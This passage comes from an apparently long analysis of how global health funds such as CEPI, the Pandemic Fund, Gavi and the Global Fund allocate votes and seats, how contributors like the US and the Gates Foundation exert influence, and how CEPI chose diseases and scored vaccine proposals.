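Suppose the five investors are all governments. One candidate has the support of the investor that gave 400 and one that gave 50, which amounts to 40% of the votes and 56.25% of the money, an average of 48.1%. The other candidate has the remaining three investors, with 60% of the votes and 43.75% of the money, and wins with 51.9%. If the investors that gave 400 and 200 had backed the same candidate, that candidate would have had 40% of the votes and 75% of the money, and won with 57.5%. A large contributor can therefore lose a run-off without the support of other substantial contributors.

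An investment proposal that wins only one of the two majorities fails, without a run-off. This makes sense because the proposal can go back to the secretariat for changes, whereas an election has to produce a winner.

CEPI also protects its independent board members from a takeover by the contributors. Changes to its articles go to the Members Meeting, where each voting board member and each member of the Investors Council has one vote. An amendment needs two thirds of all members, a majority of the independent board members and a majority of the council, so neither group can change the articles alone. If the council had 28 investors and the board had eight independents, with investors who sit on both counted once, the investors could supply the 24 votes that make up two thirds of the 36 members, but they would still need five of the independents.

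The board, which has an independent majority, must also approve any change to the council's terms of reference, including any change to the double-majority rule. The members must agree unanimously on only one decision, which is how to distribute CEPI's remaining assets to other charities if it closes down.

### How the Pandemic Fund allocates seats

The Pandemic Fund allocates nine board seats to contributing governments based on how much each has given, but it does not weight votes by contribution. The board also has nine seats for recipient countries, one for foundations and other non-profit contributors, and two for civil society organisations. The recipient countries and civil society organisations choose their own representatives.

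The Pandemic Fund's rules allocate these nine seats in rounds. The secretariat divides total government contributions by nine, and every government that gave more than the resulting threshold gets its own seat. The secretariat then removes those governments and their contributions, divides the remaining money by the number of seats left, and gives a seat to every government above the new threshold. This repeats until no government is above the threshold. The remaining governments then form groups, called constituencies, and share the seats that are left.

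The governance framework lists the pledges that contributors had announced by August 2022, which can be used to work through the method. The United States and the European Commission had each pledged US$450 million, Italy €100 million, Germany €69 million, and China and Indonesia US$50 million each. Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and eight others had pledged smaller amounts. Japan and France are listed without a figure. At the exchange rates of late August 2022, when a euro was worth about a dollar, the stated government pledges total roughly US$1,342 million.

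| Step | Money left (US$ million) | Seats left | Threshold (US$ million) | Governments above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,342 | 9 | 149 | United States, European Commission |
| 2 | 442 | 7 | 63 | Italy, Germany |
| 3 | 273 | 5 | 55 | None |

The calculation gives four single seats and leaves five for everyone else. Including the missing Japanese and French pledges would raise the thresholds but probably not change the result. If the two countries had pledged US$60 million between them, Germany would have missed the second threshold and cleared the third, but there would still have been four single seats.

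The United States and the European Commission account for US$900 million of the US$1,342 million, or 67%, and get two of the nine seats. In the five shared constituencies, each seat represents an average of about US$55 million, so a dollar there brings roughly eight times as much voting power as a dollar from the United States. The United States would have had its own seat even if it had pledged only US$150 million, so the other US$300 million brought it no additional votes.

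Small differences near a threshold can matter much more. China pledged US$50 million and just missed the third threshold. With US$56 million, it would have earned a seat of its own, leaving Japan and France aside. The same is true of Indonesia. Under the formula, medium-sized contributors therefore have a good reason to add a few million dollars, but the largest would gain no votes by adding more. The two largest pledged generously anyway, which suggests that seats were not their main motive.

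The fund recalculates the seats every two years. It counts everything contributors have paid since the start, plus signed commitments that fall due before the next recalculation. It does not count unsigned pledges. Unlike CEPI, it does not discount older contributions, so a government that has stopped giving can keep a strong position for years. For the first recalculation, governments had to sign their agreements by 30 April 2023. Contributors faced another deadline on 30 April 2025, and by that June they had signed agreements worth about US$391 million since the previous board meeting (The Pandemic Fund, 2025). The prospect of a seat may have encouraged some ministries to complete their agreements.

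### The seats in practice

The actual board was close to the calculated one. In a February 2024 list, the United States, the European Commission, Germany and Italy each had a seat of its own (The Pandemic Fund, 2024). Canada, the United Kingdom and Norway formed one constituency; Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore formed another; and France, Spain and the Netherlands formed a third. Indonesia shared a seat with the United Arab Emirates and India.

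China held the ninth seat alone, although the August 2022 pledges would not have entitled it to a seat of its own. It probably had one of the five shared seats but no partner yet. Saudi Arabia had not yet chosen a constituency at the time, and The Pandemic Fund's *Governing Board* later lists the two countries together. The comparison between the 2022 pledges and the 2024 seats is not exact, because the seats reflected signed agreements and some governments had since joined or changed their contributions.

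Countries that share a seat must agree on a position and often wait their turn to speak for the group. In the Japanese-led group, Japan was to speak for the constituency for 12 months, followed by Australia and South Korea for six months each. Singapore had only an alternate. Reaching agreement also takes time. In June 2025 the board cut the period for objecting to emergency decisions to one week, although members warned that multi-country constituencies might struggle to agree that quickly.

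Some contributors have no share in a vote. Since 2023 a government has normally needed to give US$10 million to join a voting constituency, while US$1 million is enough to join the fund. Small economies can join a constituency for less. Their minimum is the fund's total size multiplied by their share of world output, so a country with 0.1% of world output would need to give US$2 million if the fund held US$2 billion. South Africa pledged US$5 million in 2022 and New Zealand about US$1 million, but both appear in the 2024 list only as observers.

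A new contributor that joins between recalculations has to wait for a seat of its own, no matter how much it gives. It can join a constituency that invites it, or the one with the smallest total contributions. This keeps the board stable for two years, but it could deter a government that wants a say in return for a large first contribution.

### Two thirds on each side

The Pandemic Fund's board tries to decide by consensus, but a member can record an objection or abstain without blocking the decision. In June 2025 the United States abstained from the decision to accredit the United Nations Development Programme to manage the fund's projects, because it was reviewing its relations with international organisations. The board approved the accreditation and noted the abstention. At the same meeting, the Canadian, Norwegian and British constituency accepted the wording of a call for proposals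 but said it did not want that wording to become standard.

A chair or member who thinks consensus is impossible can ask for a formal vote. The proposal then needs the support of two thirds of those present in each of two blocs. The first bloc has 10 votes and consists of the nine contributing governments and the foundations. The second has 11 votes and consists of the nine recipient countries and two civil society representatives. When everyone is present, the proposal needs seven votes in the first bloc and eight in the second.

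Any four members of the same bloc can therefore block a proposal, even if the other 17 support it. The United States and the European Commission pledged most of the money, but they cannot block a proposal by themselves. They could if Germany and Italy joined them. Four recipient countries could also block a proposal, whatever the contributors wanted. The rule counts only members who are present, so if only six members of the contributors' bloc attend, three votes against are enough.

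This gives recipient countries real power over how the money is spent, which they did not have at first. Wegener explains in *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right* that the designers added an equal number of recipient-country seats after critics complained that donors dominated the board. She remained critical of the final version because civil society had only two of the 21 votes. Others might object that people who receive grants should not decide on them. The two-bloc rule partly answers both this objection and the complaint about donor dominance, because recipients cannot approve money for themselves without most of the contributors, but a majority of recipients can block priorities they reject.

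The contributor bloc includes Indonesia and India, which also qualify for grants. The fund lets each country belong to only one voting constituency, so neither can vote in both blocs.

These protections also make it easy for a minority to prevent action. That may be acceptable for a fund that approves grants in occasional rounds and can improve a proposal before the next one. It would burden a research fund that makes many small scientific decisions, which may be one reason CEPI delegates most of its decisions.

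### Gavi, the Global Fund and EDCTP3

Gavi fixes its seats by type of organisation, so that a larger contribution does not automatically bring more votes. Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017) divides the 18 representative seats as follows:

| Who holds the seats | Votes |
|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Governments of developing countries | 5 |
| WHO, UNICEF, World Bank and Gates Foundation, one each | 4 |
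| Vaccine manufacturers, one seat each for industrialised and developing countries | 2 |
| Civil society | 1 |
| Research institutes | 1 |

As of May 2026, Gavi's board had 27 votes, 18 held by representative members and nine by independent members. Each constituency chooses its own candidate, and the board then appoints them. In June 2026, the candidates put forward included a new member for vaccine manufacturers in developing countries (Gavi, 2026).

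Like the Pandemic Fund, Gavi looks for consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the members present and voting, or 18 votes if all 27 vote. The 18 representatives could in theory pass a proposal against all nine independents, who would need one more vote to block it. The donor governments and the Gates Foundation have six votes between them, four short of the ten needed to block a proposal.

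The six contributors could block a proposal at a poorly attended meeting if all of them were there. Gavi needs 14 members for a valid meeting. If only 14 attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority takes ten votes, so five are enough to block. But the six could never pass a proposal without other members' votes.

Money and votes are only weakly connected at Gavi. The Gates Foundation pledged US$1.6 billion, equal to about 18% of the US$9 billion that Gavi reported raising in 2025, but its single vote is less than 4% of the total. The foundation does have a permanent seat, while dozens of donor governments share five. Under the statutes, no decision binds the organisations that send representatives, and a representative does not have to support a decision that conflicts with its organisation's own rules.

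The Global Fund's board has two voting blocs of equal size, an arrangement the Pandemic Fund later adopted in a slightly different form. The donor bloc has ten votes, with eight for government constituencies, one for private foundations and one for companies. The other bloc also has ten, with seven for regional groups of recipient countries, two for groups of non-governmental organisations and one for communities living with the diseases. When the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of those present in each bloc. If everyone attends, that means seven of the ten votes in each bloc, so four members of either one can prevent a decision.

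Voting shares are permanent at Global Health EDCTP3, a European-African research partnership. Its governing board has six representatives from the European Commission and six from the EDCTP Association, through which the member countries take part, and each side holds 50% of the voting rights. DSW's *The third EDCTP is born* traces this split to the EU regulation behind the partnership, under which the board formally has only these two members.

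The Commission and the association have to agree on every budget and call for proposals because neither can outvote the other. The association has to settle its own disagreements before it can use its half of the votes. At present, three of its representatives come from Europe and three from Africa. DZS's *Health Working Group* (2026) reports that the partnership has 49 members and €1.84 billion in total resources. A new member country can gain influence within the association, but it does not change the balance of votes between the association and the Commission.

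With a fixed split, the partners don't have to recalculate votes whenever one of them pays more. It works best with two sides that need each other and expect to stay. If one side cut its contribution sharply, it would still have half the votes, and the other could do little except accept this or renegotiate the regulation.

### Money and votes compared

The table assumes that every board member attends. For the Pandemic Fund, it uses the August 2022 pledges with stated amounts, including those of the foundations. The largest contributors often lack the votes to pass a proposal, but their ability to block one varies widely. Two contributors with about two thirds of the Pandemic Fund's money cannot block a proposal, while one investor with half of the money in the invented CEPI example has enough votes to do so.

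| Fund and group | Share of money | Share of votes | Can the group block a proposal by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI board: all investors | Nearly all | 33% (4 of 12) | Only if it needs three quarters of the board |
| CEPI Investors Council: largest investor in the invented example | 50% | 20% (1 of 5) | Yes, if the proposal exceeds US$100 million |
| Pandemic Fund: United States and European Commission | 65% | 10% (2 of 21) | No |
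| Pandemic Fund: Italy and Germany | 12% | 10% (2 of 21) | No |
| Pandemic Fund: all other contributing governments | 20% | 24% (5 of 21) | Yes |
| Pandemic Fund: foundations | 3% | 5% (1 of 21) | No |
| Pandemic Fund: recipient countries and civil society | None | 52% (11 of 21) | Yes |
| Gavi: Gates Foundation | About 18% | 4% (1 of 27) | No |
| Gavi: donor governments and Gates Foundation | Nearly all | 22% (6 of 27) | No |
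| Global Fund: donor bloc | Nearly all | 50% (10 of 20) | Yes |
| EDCTP3: European Commission | Does not affect votes | 50% | Yes |

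## Influence outside the voting rules

A contributor can influence a fund without winning a vote. It can withhold money, restrict how its money is spent, or talk privately with the fund's staff before the board meets. This influence is hard to measure because funds publish their voting rules but few of their negotiations, and because a fund that does what a contributor wanted may have planned to do it anyway. The dispute between the United States and Gavi in 2025 and 2026 left an unusually full public record, but the two sides still give different accounts of what the American money achieved.

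### How the United States stopped paying

The United States used to be Gavi's third-largest contributor, after the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation, and provided about 12% of its funding in 2024, according to Powers Health (2025). On 25 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that this support would end in a recorded video he had sent to Gavi's fundraising summit in Brussels.

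ASCP's *Kennedy Says US Will Not Provide Financial Support To Gavi* (2025) reports that Kennedy said he admired much of Gavi's work but accused it of neglecting "the key issue of vaccine safety". He objected to its recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and to DTPw, an older type of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. According to a discussion at CSIS, a Washington research institute, he also accused Gavi of joining WHO in stifling dissent during the pandemic. Gavi replied that where hospitals are hard to reach, the stronger protection from DTPw far outweighs its temporary side effects.

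The dispute later centred on thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. At Gavi's board meeting in December 2025, one member raised concerns about it and indicated that unless Gavi changed its range of vaccines, the United States would suspend its funding and Gavi would lose access to a credit line from the Development Finance Corporation, a US government lender. Gavi's published minutes do not name the member. The chair of the board's programme and policy committee answered that current evidence supported the safety of thimerosal in multi-dose vials.

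The demand became public in January 2026, when a US health official told Reuters that the government would withhold new money until Gavi had drawn up a plan to remove thimerosal and started to carry it out. According to The Straits Times' *US conditions funding to global vaccine group Gavi on dropping mercury-based preservative*, the condition also applied to US$300 million that the previous administration had pledged with Congress's approval. Gavi's spokesperson said that the board would have to decide on any such change and would follow the scientific consensus.

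By then, the United States had also lost its board seat because it had not made a new pledge. Devex's *US loses Gavi board seat after withholding funding* explains that Gavi's donor governments decide among themselves who fills their seats, based on what each has committed for the current five-year period.

### The evidence on thimerosal

Thimerosal is about half mercury by weight. Manufacturers have used it since the 1930s to stop bacteria and fungi from growing in vaccines and other medicines. NPR's *U.S. ultimatum to vaccine group* (2026) explains that it is most useful in multi-dose vials, because each needle can carry germs into the vial. Rich countries mostly use single-dose vials, which cost more and take up more refrigerator space. About 14% of Gavi's vaccine portfolio contains thimerosal, including the pentavalent vaccine, a single injection against five childhood diseases.

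Kennedy calls the mercury in thimerosal a "very potent neurotoxin", and anti-vaccine groups have claimed for decades that the preservative is linked to autism. Health authorities have investigated since the 1990s and found no such link. Medical Brief reports that WHO's advisory committee found no evidence of toxicity in infants, children or adults who had received thimerosal in vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration, both part of Kennedy's department, also found no evidence of harm. The European Medicines Agency and the American Academy of Pediatrics agree.

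The US government also argues that children in poor countries should get the same mercury-free vaccines as children in America and Europe, where manufacturers removed mercury from most childhood vaccines about 25 years ago. This shows that a country can manage without thimerosal if it can afford the alternatives, but not that thimerosal is dangerous. If Gavi dropped the existing vaccines before it had enough replacements, some children would go unprotected against diseases that can kill them, a much better-established risk than any from thimerosal.

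### How the money came back

The American position began to change in spring 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators on 2 June that President Trump had asked the State Department to let Kennedy lead on Gavi because of his strong views on vaccine safety. In May, however, the department decided to re-engage, according to NTD's *Rubio Says US Going to Reengage With Global Vaccine Alliance*. Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, also said in May that Gavi was already moving away from vaccines with the preservative.

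Gavi's board met on 1 and 2 July. The decisions Gavi announced afterwards covered its targets, borrowing, African manufacturing and support for fragile countries, but not thimerosal.

On 29 July the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the United States would immediately release US$600 million for Gavi, all the money Congress had approved for the fiscal years 2025 and 2026. According to HHS, Gavi had committed to "make every effort", together with its board and the countries concerned, to replace four groups of vaccines:

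- Pentavalent vaccines would give way to hexavalent ones, which also protect against polio.
- Vaccines against meningitis A would give way to ones that cover more strains of the bacterium.
- Pneumococcal vaccines with thimerosal would also give way to ones that cover more strains.
- Hepatitis B vaccines would give way to mercury-free versions.

Gavi also promised to set up a permanent function in its secretariat to monitor vaccine science and safety. The United States said it expected to return to the board and would base any future support on Gavi's progress. It also said none of its money could reach WHO through Gavi.

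The US government presented all this as the result of its pressure. It also listed requested reforms that Gavi had already carried out: Gavi had stopped promoting and buying COVID-19 vaccines for routine programmes, reduced its staff in Geneva and cut funding for partners, including WHO.

Gavi said that replacing the vaccines was work in progress. It had supported the hexavalent and broader meningitis vaccines since 2023, it said, but a lack of money had slowed their adoption (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding*). Any change still needed the board's approval and depended on demand from countries, manufacturing capacity and price. Gavi also said that other contributors' money already covered WHO's work, so the American money would go towards buying vaccines, as it had in the past. The restriction therefore seems to have changed little beyond the bookkeeping. A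 similar restriction could do more harm in a fund where one contributor supplied most of the money, because the others might not be able to cover the excluded work.

### What the pressure achieved

The United States got less than it had demanded. In January it wanted Gavi to plan the removal of thimerosal and start carrying out the plan before it would release any money. In July it released the money in return for a promise to try to remove thimerosal, before Gavi's board had voted on any replacement. The next ordinary board meeting was scheduled for early December, according to the calendar published with Gavi's *Board papers*.

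Some of the promised changes also had support for other reasons. The boards of Gavi and the Global Polio Eradication Initiative had discussed wider use of the hexavalent vaccine in December 2025, according to allAfrica's *Gavi and Global Polio Eradication Initiative Boards Convene for Second Joint Session*. A board that considered thimerosal safe could still prefer a vaccine that also prevents polio. American pressure may have moved these vaccines up Gavi's list of priorities. Whether that is good for children depends partly on what Gavi gives up to pay for the vaccines.

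The claim about staff cuts is also hard to assess. According to Gavi's minutes, its board received a progress report on the review of the secretariat and its costs in July 2025, only a month after Kennedy's video. On its reform website, Gavi presents the restructuring of its secretariat and partnerships as part of its own programme. But the United States probably contributed to the cuts in another way, since Gavi was saving money partly to make up for the missing American payments.

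The US government had its own reasons to settle. Washington Examiner's *Vaccine alliance Gavi sees $600 million in funding restored* reports that the US$600 million would have expired on 30 September if the administration had not used it. Senators from both parties had campaigned for its release. One of them, Susan Collins, credited "our recent outreach" to the State Department, according to TAG24's *US to restore hundreds of millions in funding to Gavi*. Rubio had cited concerns in Congress and the administration's global health goals, and an Ebola outbreak was under way in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A loosely worded commitment may have suited both sides, because the administration could claim a success and Gavi could say its board remained free to decide.

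The evidence indicates that the United States, by withholding money, got Gavi to make public commitments about which vaccines it would buy, although Gavi did not share the safety concern behind those commitments. We do not know from this how long Gavi would otherwise have kept buying vaccines with thimerosal.

The American share of the votes does little to explain the outcome. Before the dispute, the United States supplied 12% or 13% of Gavi's money and held one of about 27 votes, or less than 4%. When it obtained the commitments, it had no vote. The US$600 million equalled only about 6% of Gavi's planned spending for 2026–2030, but two thirds of the US$0.9 billion in that plan that still lacked firm funding. A contributor's bargaining power seems to depend more on how badly the fund needs its next payment than on its share of the total.

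The United States may find it harder to get its seat back than to get the commitments. The European Commission, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and Norway lead the five donor constituencies for 2026, so the other donors would have to make room. Gavi's staff cannot promise the United States a place.

### The Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation's influence on Gavi is harder to trace because it has not depended on a public threat. The foundation pledged US$750 million when Gavi was being set up and has remained one of its largest contributors.

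In a 2014 ethnographic study of Gavi, the anthropologist Katerini Storeng examined how this relationship affected priorities in its grants for strengthening health systems, which can mean anything from buying vaccine refrigerators to training and paying nurses. Storeng found that people in and around Gavi disagreed about what the term meant, and that in practice the grants came to reflect what she called the "Gates approach", a preference for targeted technical solutions with measurable results. Broader ideas of a health system, which include its politics and its place in society, became less influential.

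In a 2017 article in *The Lancet*, Chelsea Clinton and Devi Sridhar compared the finances of WHO, the World Bank, the Global Fund and Gavi. They found that the United States, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation had a disproportionate role in financing three of the four. Money was also shifting from general, long-term budgets towards discretionary funding and narrowly defined problems, which let donors control and monitor its use more closely.

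Neither study can show what Gavi would have done without the foundation. An ethnographer can learn how staff and partners understood the pressures on them, but those pressures may also have come from elsewhere, since several governments like programmes whose results they can count and Gavi was created to deliver vaccines. Financial flows show who could exert influence, but not how often anyone did. Still, the two kinds of evidence are broadly consistent, and it would be surprising if a contributor of this size had no effect on priorities.

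The foundation's defenders can reply that Gavi might never have existed without the foundation's early money. Governments often wait for proof that an organisation works before they commit large sums, whereas a foundation can pay for the first years and accept the risk of failure. CEPI benefited similarly when it entered its current funding round with money from Gates and Wellcome already in hand. Early money is especially useful if the fund can spend it freely, because a new organisation does not yet know exactly what it will need.

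The defence is a convincing argument for accepting the money, but it doesn't address the concern about priorities. A founding contributor helps to define a fund's purpose before there is a board to vote on it. Later contributors can argue over which vaccines Gavi should buy, but they would find it much harder to turn Gavi into an organisation that mainly pays nurses.

The foundation also takes part in several organisations whose work overlaps. It is a core partner in the polio initiative and a member of Gavi's board, and it had representatives at the joint session in December 2025 where the two boards discussed the hexavalent vaccine. It can make the same case in both places, which gives it more opportunities to persuade others than its single vote at Gavi suggests, although its presence at a meeting doesn't prove that it changed the result.

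### Earmarks, private talks, staff and evaluators

A contributor can also change what a fund does without threatening to leave, by offering extra money for a specific purpose. After its budget shrank, Gavi planned to support malaria vaccines for only 70% of eligible children in areas with moderate or high transmission. Addeh reported in *Gavi Secures $214m to Reverse Malaria Vaccine Funding Cuts* (2026) that GiveWell, a charity research and grantmaking organisation, had committed up to US$214 million to raise this to 85%. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also funds AI safety research. Gavi's board still had to approve the grant in December 2026.

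A grant for malaria vaccines would reverse one of Gavi's cuts with about 2% of its five-year budget. The board could refuse, but turning down malaria vaccines for children would be hard to explain in public. Countries also help pay for the doses, so accepting the grant could commit some of their money too. That may well be a good use of it, since malaria kills hundreds of thousands of young children a year. But the decision to fund malaria vaccines over other underfunded ones would have come largely from outside the board.

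Private talks between a fund and individual investors are normal. Under CEPI's terms of reference, discussion in the Investors Council does not replace bilateral communication between an investor and CEPI, and an investor can have such communication written into its contribution agreement. A ministry, for example, may have questions about an audit or a payment that don't concern the other investors. But an investor could also use a private conversation to object to a project before it reaches the council, and the other investors might never know that the project had been under discussion.

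CEPI partly offsets this by sending board papers to all council members at the same time as to the board. Small investors can see the proposals even if they have no representative on the board, and the council's chair can usually pass on their views. Gavi's donors coordinate in separate meetings. The programme for the July 2026 board meeting, included in Gavi's *Board papers*, listed one for the donor constituency and another for donors together with recipient countries. Board members may therefore know which proposals have enough support before the board meets.

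Gavi and the United States also reached their agreement through direct talks, on a matter that only the board could decide. A fund could reduce this risk by requiring its staff to tell the whole board about any commitment a contributor seeks before agreeing to it.

An organisation can also influence a fund by seconding, or lending, employees to it. WHO, for example, lends staff to the Pandemic Fund's secretariat, which checks applications, and WHO can also run projects that the fund pays for. Its experts bring knowledge that a small secretariat would otherwise have to buy, but they may expect to return to WHO. Although this does not show that WHO has gained any grant unfairly, the fund has a good reason to keep seconded staff away from applications that involve their employer, including when that employer is a contributor.

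Contributors can also pay the people who judge whether a fund works. The Gates Foundation is the main funder of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. In the 2010s, Gavi hired a team led by the institute to evaluate its programmes in several countries. If the evaluators had criticised Gavi, they would have been criticising one of their main funder's largest investments. They may still have been entirely fair, and few institutes have comparable expertise.

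Gavi now has an Evaluation Advisory Committee with nine members, seven of them independent experts. The other two come from the board's seats for research institutes and civil society, so no donor government or foundation has a representative on it. This gives contributors less control over the evaluations, but an evaluator may still have financial ties to a contributor, which Gavi would have to check for when it awards the contract.

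### What has protected the funds

Having many medium-sized contributors helped Gavi most during the dispute. It went without American money for more than a year and still had firm funding for about nine tenths of its spending plan. As far as the public record shows, no other donor followed the United States in making its money conditional on the removal of thimerosal. But Gavi still had to cut its plans and staff, and it needed the US$600 million enough to negotiate.

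Multi-year agreements make it harder for a contributor to add conditions once a fund is operating. The strongest example is IFFIm, where governments owe their later payments to bondholders. A new minister therefore cannot easily use the next instalment to demand a different vaccine policy. The American pledge did not give Gavi this protection.

A signed agreement protects the fund only against conditions that a contributor tries to add later. When Gavi accepted the US$600 million, for example, it became legally bound by the American ban on passing any of the money to WHO. Governments that have pledged but not yet signed can still ask for such terms. A fund therefore has good reason to use one standard agreement for all contributors and to publish any exceptions.

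Gavi's reserves have protected it less than one might expect. Its credit line with the European Investment Bank depends on other donors' pledges. In July 2026 the board also set aside US$250 million for unforeseen needs in fragile and humanitarian settings, but this is less than one year of the former American contribution and is not meant to replace it. The threat to the US credit line showed that a fund could lose its largest contribution and its emergency loan at once if the same donor controls both. An independent reserve would have to come from money the fund already holds, and contributors may not like that money sitting unused while children need vaccines.

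Independent board members and formal procedures mainly helped Gavi by limiting what its staff could promise. In January 2026 the secretariat could truthfully tell the United States that it had no power to remove thimerosal by itself. The July commitment left the decision to the board, where independent members outnumber the contributors' representatives, but the board might now find it awkward to reject what the secretariat promised. The procedure would have protected the board better if Gavi had taken the proposed terms to the board meeting four weeks earlier, assuming the talks were far enough along.

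## How priorities are set and projects chosen

A research fund has to choose which problems to work on and which applicants to fund. CEPI first did both in 2016 and 2017, when it picked Lassa fever, Nipah and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) as its first diseases and then selected vaccine projects against them. CEPI and its staff later published many details of the process, including how its scientific advisers voted and how outside reviewers scored each proposal.

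### How CEPI chose its first diseases

CEPI started from a list of diseases that WHO considered likely to cause severe epidemics. According to a WHO document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), experts reviewed that list using questionnaires, ratings of diseases against several criteria, and the Delphi technique, in which people give their views separately and revise them after seeing the group's answers.

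CEPI's *Preliminary Business Plan 2017-2021* (2016) found little overlap between other organisations' lists of diseases. A CEPI task team took diseases from two of these lists and scored 12, counting the coronaviruses as one disease. It looked for diseases that could cause an epidemic but offered vaccine makers only a small market.

The team prioritized feasibility. It asked whether a vaccine candidate had protected animals, preferably ones closer to humans than mice, and whether a workable manufacturing method existed. It also looked for a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that indicates whether someone is protected. It gave less weight to how much harm a disease could do and how easily it could spread. The team judged five diseases ready for immediate investment and four more possible but held back by technical problems. The rest had no candidate ready for funding.

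These criteria made sense for a new fund that wanted a measurable result within a year or two. But they favour diseases scientists have already studied. A dangerous disease could score badly simply because nobody had paid for the early research.

The task team's ranking was provisional, and CEPI's Scientific Advisory Committee made its own choice in November 2016. Twenty members had three votes each. *Accelerating Vaccine Development for Epidemic Preparedness* (Hatchett, 2017), by CEPI's chief executive, reports the result.

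| Disease | Votes | CEPI's first call for vaccine projects |
|---|---|---|
| MERS | 20 | January 2017 |
| Lassa fever | 15 | January 2017 |
| Nipah | 11 | January 2017 |
| Chikungunya | 9 | January 2019 |
| Rift Valley fever | 5 | January 2019 |

Every member voted for MERS, but third place was close. If two members had voted for chikungunya instead of Nipah, chikungunya would have taken third place by 11 votes to nine. The votes do not show how strongly members felt about their choices. CEPI's *Programme Document* (2019) says the committee considered public health impact and the feasibility of a vaccine, but a member could vote without saying how much weight each criterion deserved.

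CEPI left out some well-known threats because it expected others to fund work on them. CEPI's *Summary from SAC Proceedings* (2018), the record of an advisers' meeting, lists the 2016 assumptions that Zika research was well funded and that vaccines for Zika and chikungunya would probably find a market. For Ebola, CEPI planned only to fill gaps in existing work. By September 2018, there had been new Ebola outbreaks and Zika funding had declined. A fund that leaves out problems because others are working on them therefore has to check regularly whether that work is continuing.

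### How new money reopened the list

The advisers met in September 2018 to discuss new areas for investment because the European Commission might provide €90 million over the next two years. The money could go only to new projects, and the Commission would pay 70% of their cost, so CEPI would have had to add about €39 million of its own to use all of it.

The committee could not agree on whether to support chikungunya vaccines. Several were almost ready for phase 3 trials, so CEPI had a good chance of an early success. Some members doubted that anyone could run such a trial, because chikungunya outbreaks are sudden and hard to predict. Members also asked whether a commercial market existed, what would happen if CEPI did not pay, and why it should support chikungunya but not Zika. WHO had also lowered chikungunya's priority since 2016.

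Four months later CEPI invited proposals for chikungunya and Rift Valley fever. Its list now included all five diseases that had received votes in 2016, and they were still its priorities when CEPI (2021) set out its strategy for 2022–2026. The Commission's offer rewarded CEPI for starting something new but did not determine which diseases it added. CEPI also had a scientific reason to look to other diseases. When it asked developers for more candidates against Lassa, MERS and Nipah, it found no compelling ones beyond those it was already funding or considering.

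### How reviewers scored the proposals

CEPI received 33 preliminary proposals in its first call, and its advisers selected 18 for full review. According to *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases*, the applicants for these 18 requested more than US$700 million in total, with a median of US$35 million per proposal. All but one of the proposals were at the preclinical stage. The paper's analysis assumed that CEPI could afford no more than 14 of them.

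CEPI recruited 44 outside experts, and three to five of them assessed each proposal. They estimated five probabilities:

- that the applicant was competent to do the work;
- that the vaccine was technically feasible up to the end of phase 2;
- that someone could manufacture it quickly and in sufficient quantity;
- that it would be useful against the target disease;
- that its underlying technology would be useful against new diseases.

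CEPI multiplied the first four probabilities to get the likelihood of a useful vaccine for the target disease. For Proposal 13, one of the two strongest, this was 0.94 × 0.87 × 0.93 × 0.81 = 0.62. Replacing the fourth probability with the fifth gave the likelihood of a technology that could help against a new disease. If CEPI had added the probabilities instead of multiplying them, a high score for the applicant could have made up for a very low score for manufacturing.

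The next step combined the two likelihoods into a single value, using preferences from a survey of the advisers. With their average answers, the formula is roughly:

Value = [0.72 × v(target disease) + 0.28 × v(new diseases)] ÷ 1.22^years

The function v turns each likelihood into a value. The advisers gave extra weight to strong candidates: on average, they valued raising the likelihood for the target disease from 40% to 60% as much as raising it from 10% to 40%. Their average discount rate was 22% a year, so they valued a project that took six years about a third less than an equally promising one that took four.

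Advisers gave the target diseases anywhere from 50% to 90% of the weight. But more than 90% of the uncertainty in the proposals' values came from differences between the reviewers' estimates, so better information about the projects would have helped CEPI more than agreement on the weights.

### Where the advisers departed from the scores

The advisers saw the scores at their meeting in August 2017 and recommended 14 of the 18 proposals. The table shows six of the 18. The combined figure is the likelihood of a useful vaccine for the target disease.

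| Proposal | Applicant | Feasibility | Manufacturing | Use against target | Combined | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 94% | 87% | 93% | 81% | 62% | Yes |
| 9 | 89% | 81% | 82% | 83% | 49% | Yes |
| 16 | 77% | 68% | 78% | 60% | 25% | **No** |
| 2 | 83% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 25% | **No** |
| 5 | 78% | 38% | 65% | 58% | 11% | **Yes** |
| 4 | 78% | 38% | 66% | 46% | 9% | **Yes** |

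Proposals 4 and 5 had the lowest combined likelihoods of the 18, yet the advisers preferred them to two proposals that scored more than twice as high. The study's main explanation is that the advisers wanted several technologies for each disease. If every Nipah vaccine used the same technology, one unexpected safety problem could end all of them. The scoring method rated each proposal separately, so it did not count this diversity.

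The advisers also thought some of the budgets would grow once work began, so a cheap proposal gained less from its low price than it did in the model. The study is unclear about the role of feasibility. It reports that the advisers emphasised feasibility less than the model's scoring did, but later names it as one of the criteria they seemed to emphasise. A fund could avoid this uncertainty by asking its advisers to write down why they departed from the scores each time they do so.

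The study concludes that the model broadly matched the advisers' decisions, but this match is weak evidence that either was right. Any two selections of 14 from the same 18 proposals share at least ten, and two random selections share about 11 on average. The advisers' list shared 12 with the 14 proposals that had the highest combined likelihoods. The advisers had also seen the model's results before they decided, and the model used their preferences. A better test would be whether the high-scoring proposals went on to produce better vaccines.

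### From the board's approval to a contract

The final stages of selection were quick. In 2017, outside experts had from 16 July to 3 August to review the full proposals. The advisers met on 23 August, and the board considered their recommendations on 21 September, about eight months after CEPI opened the call.

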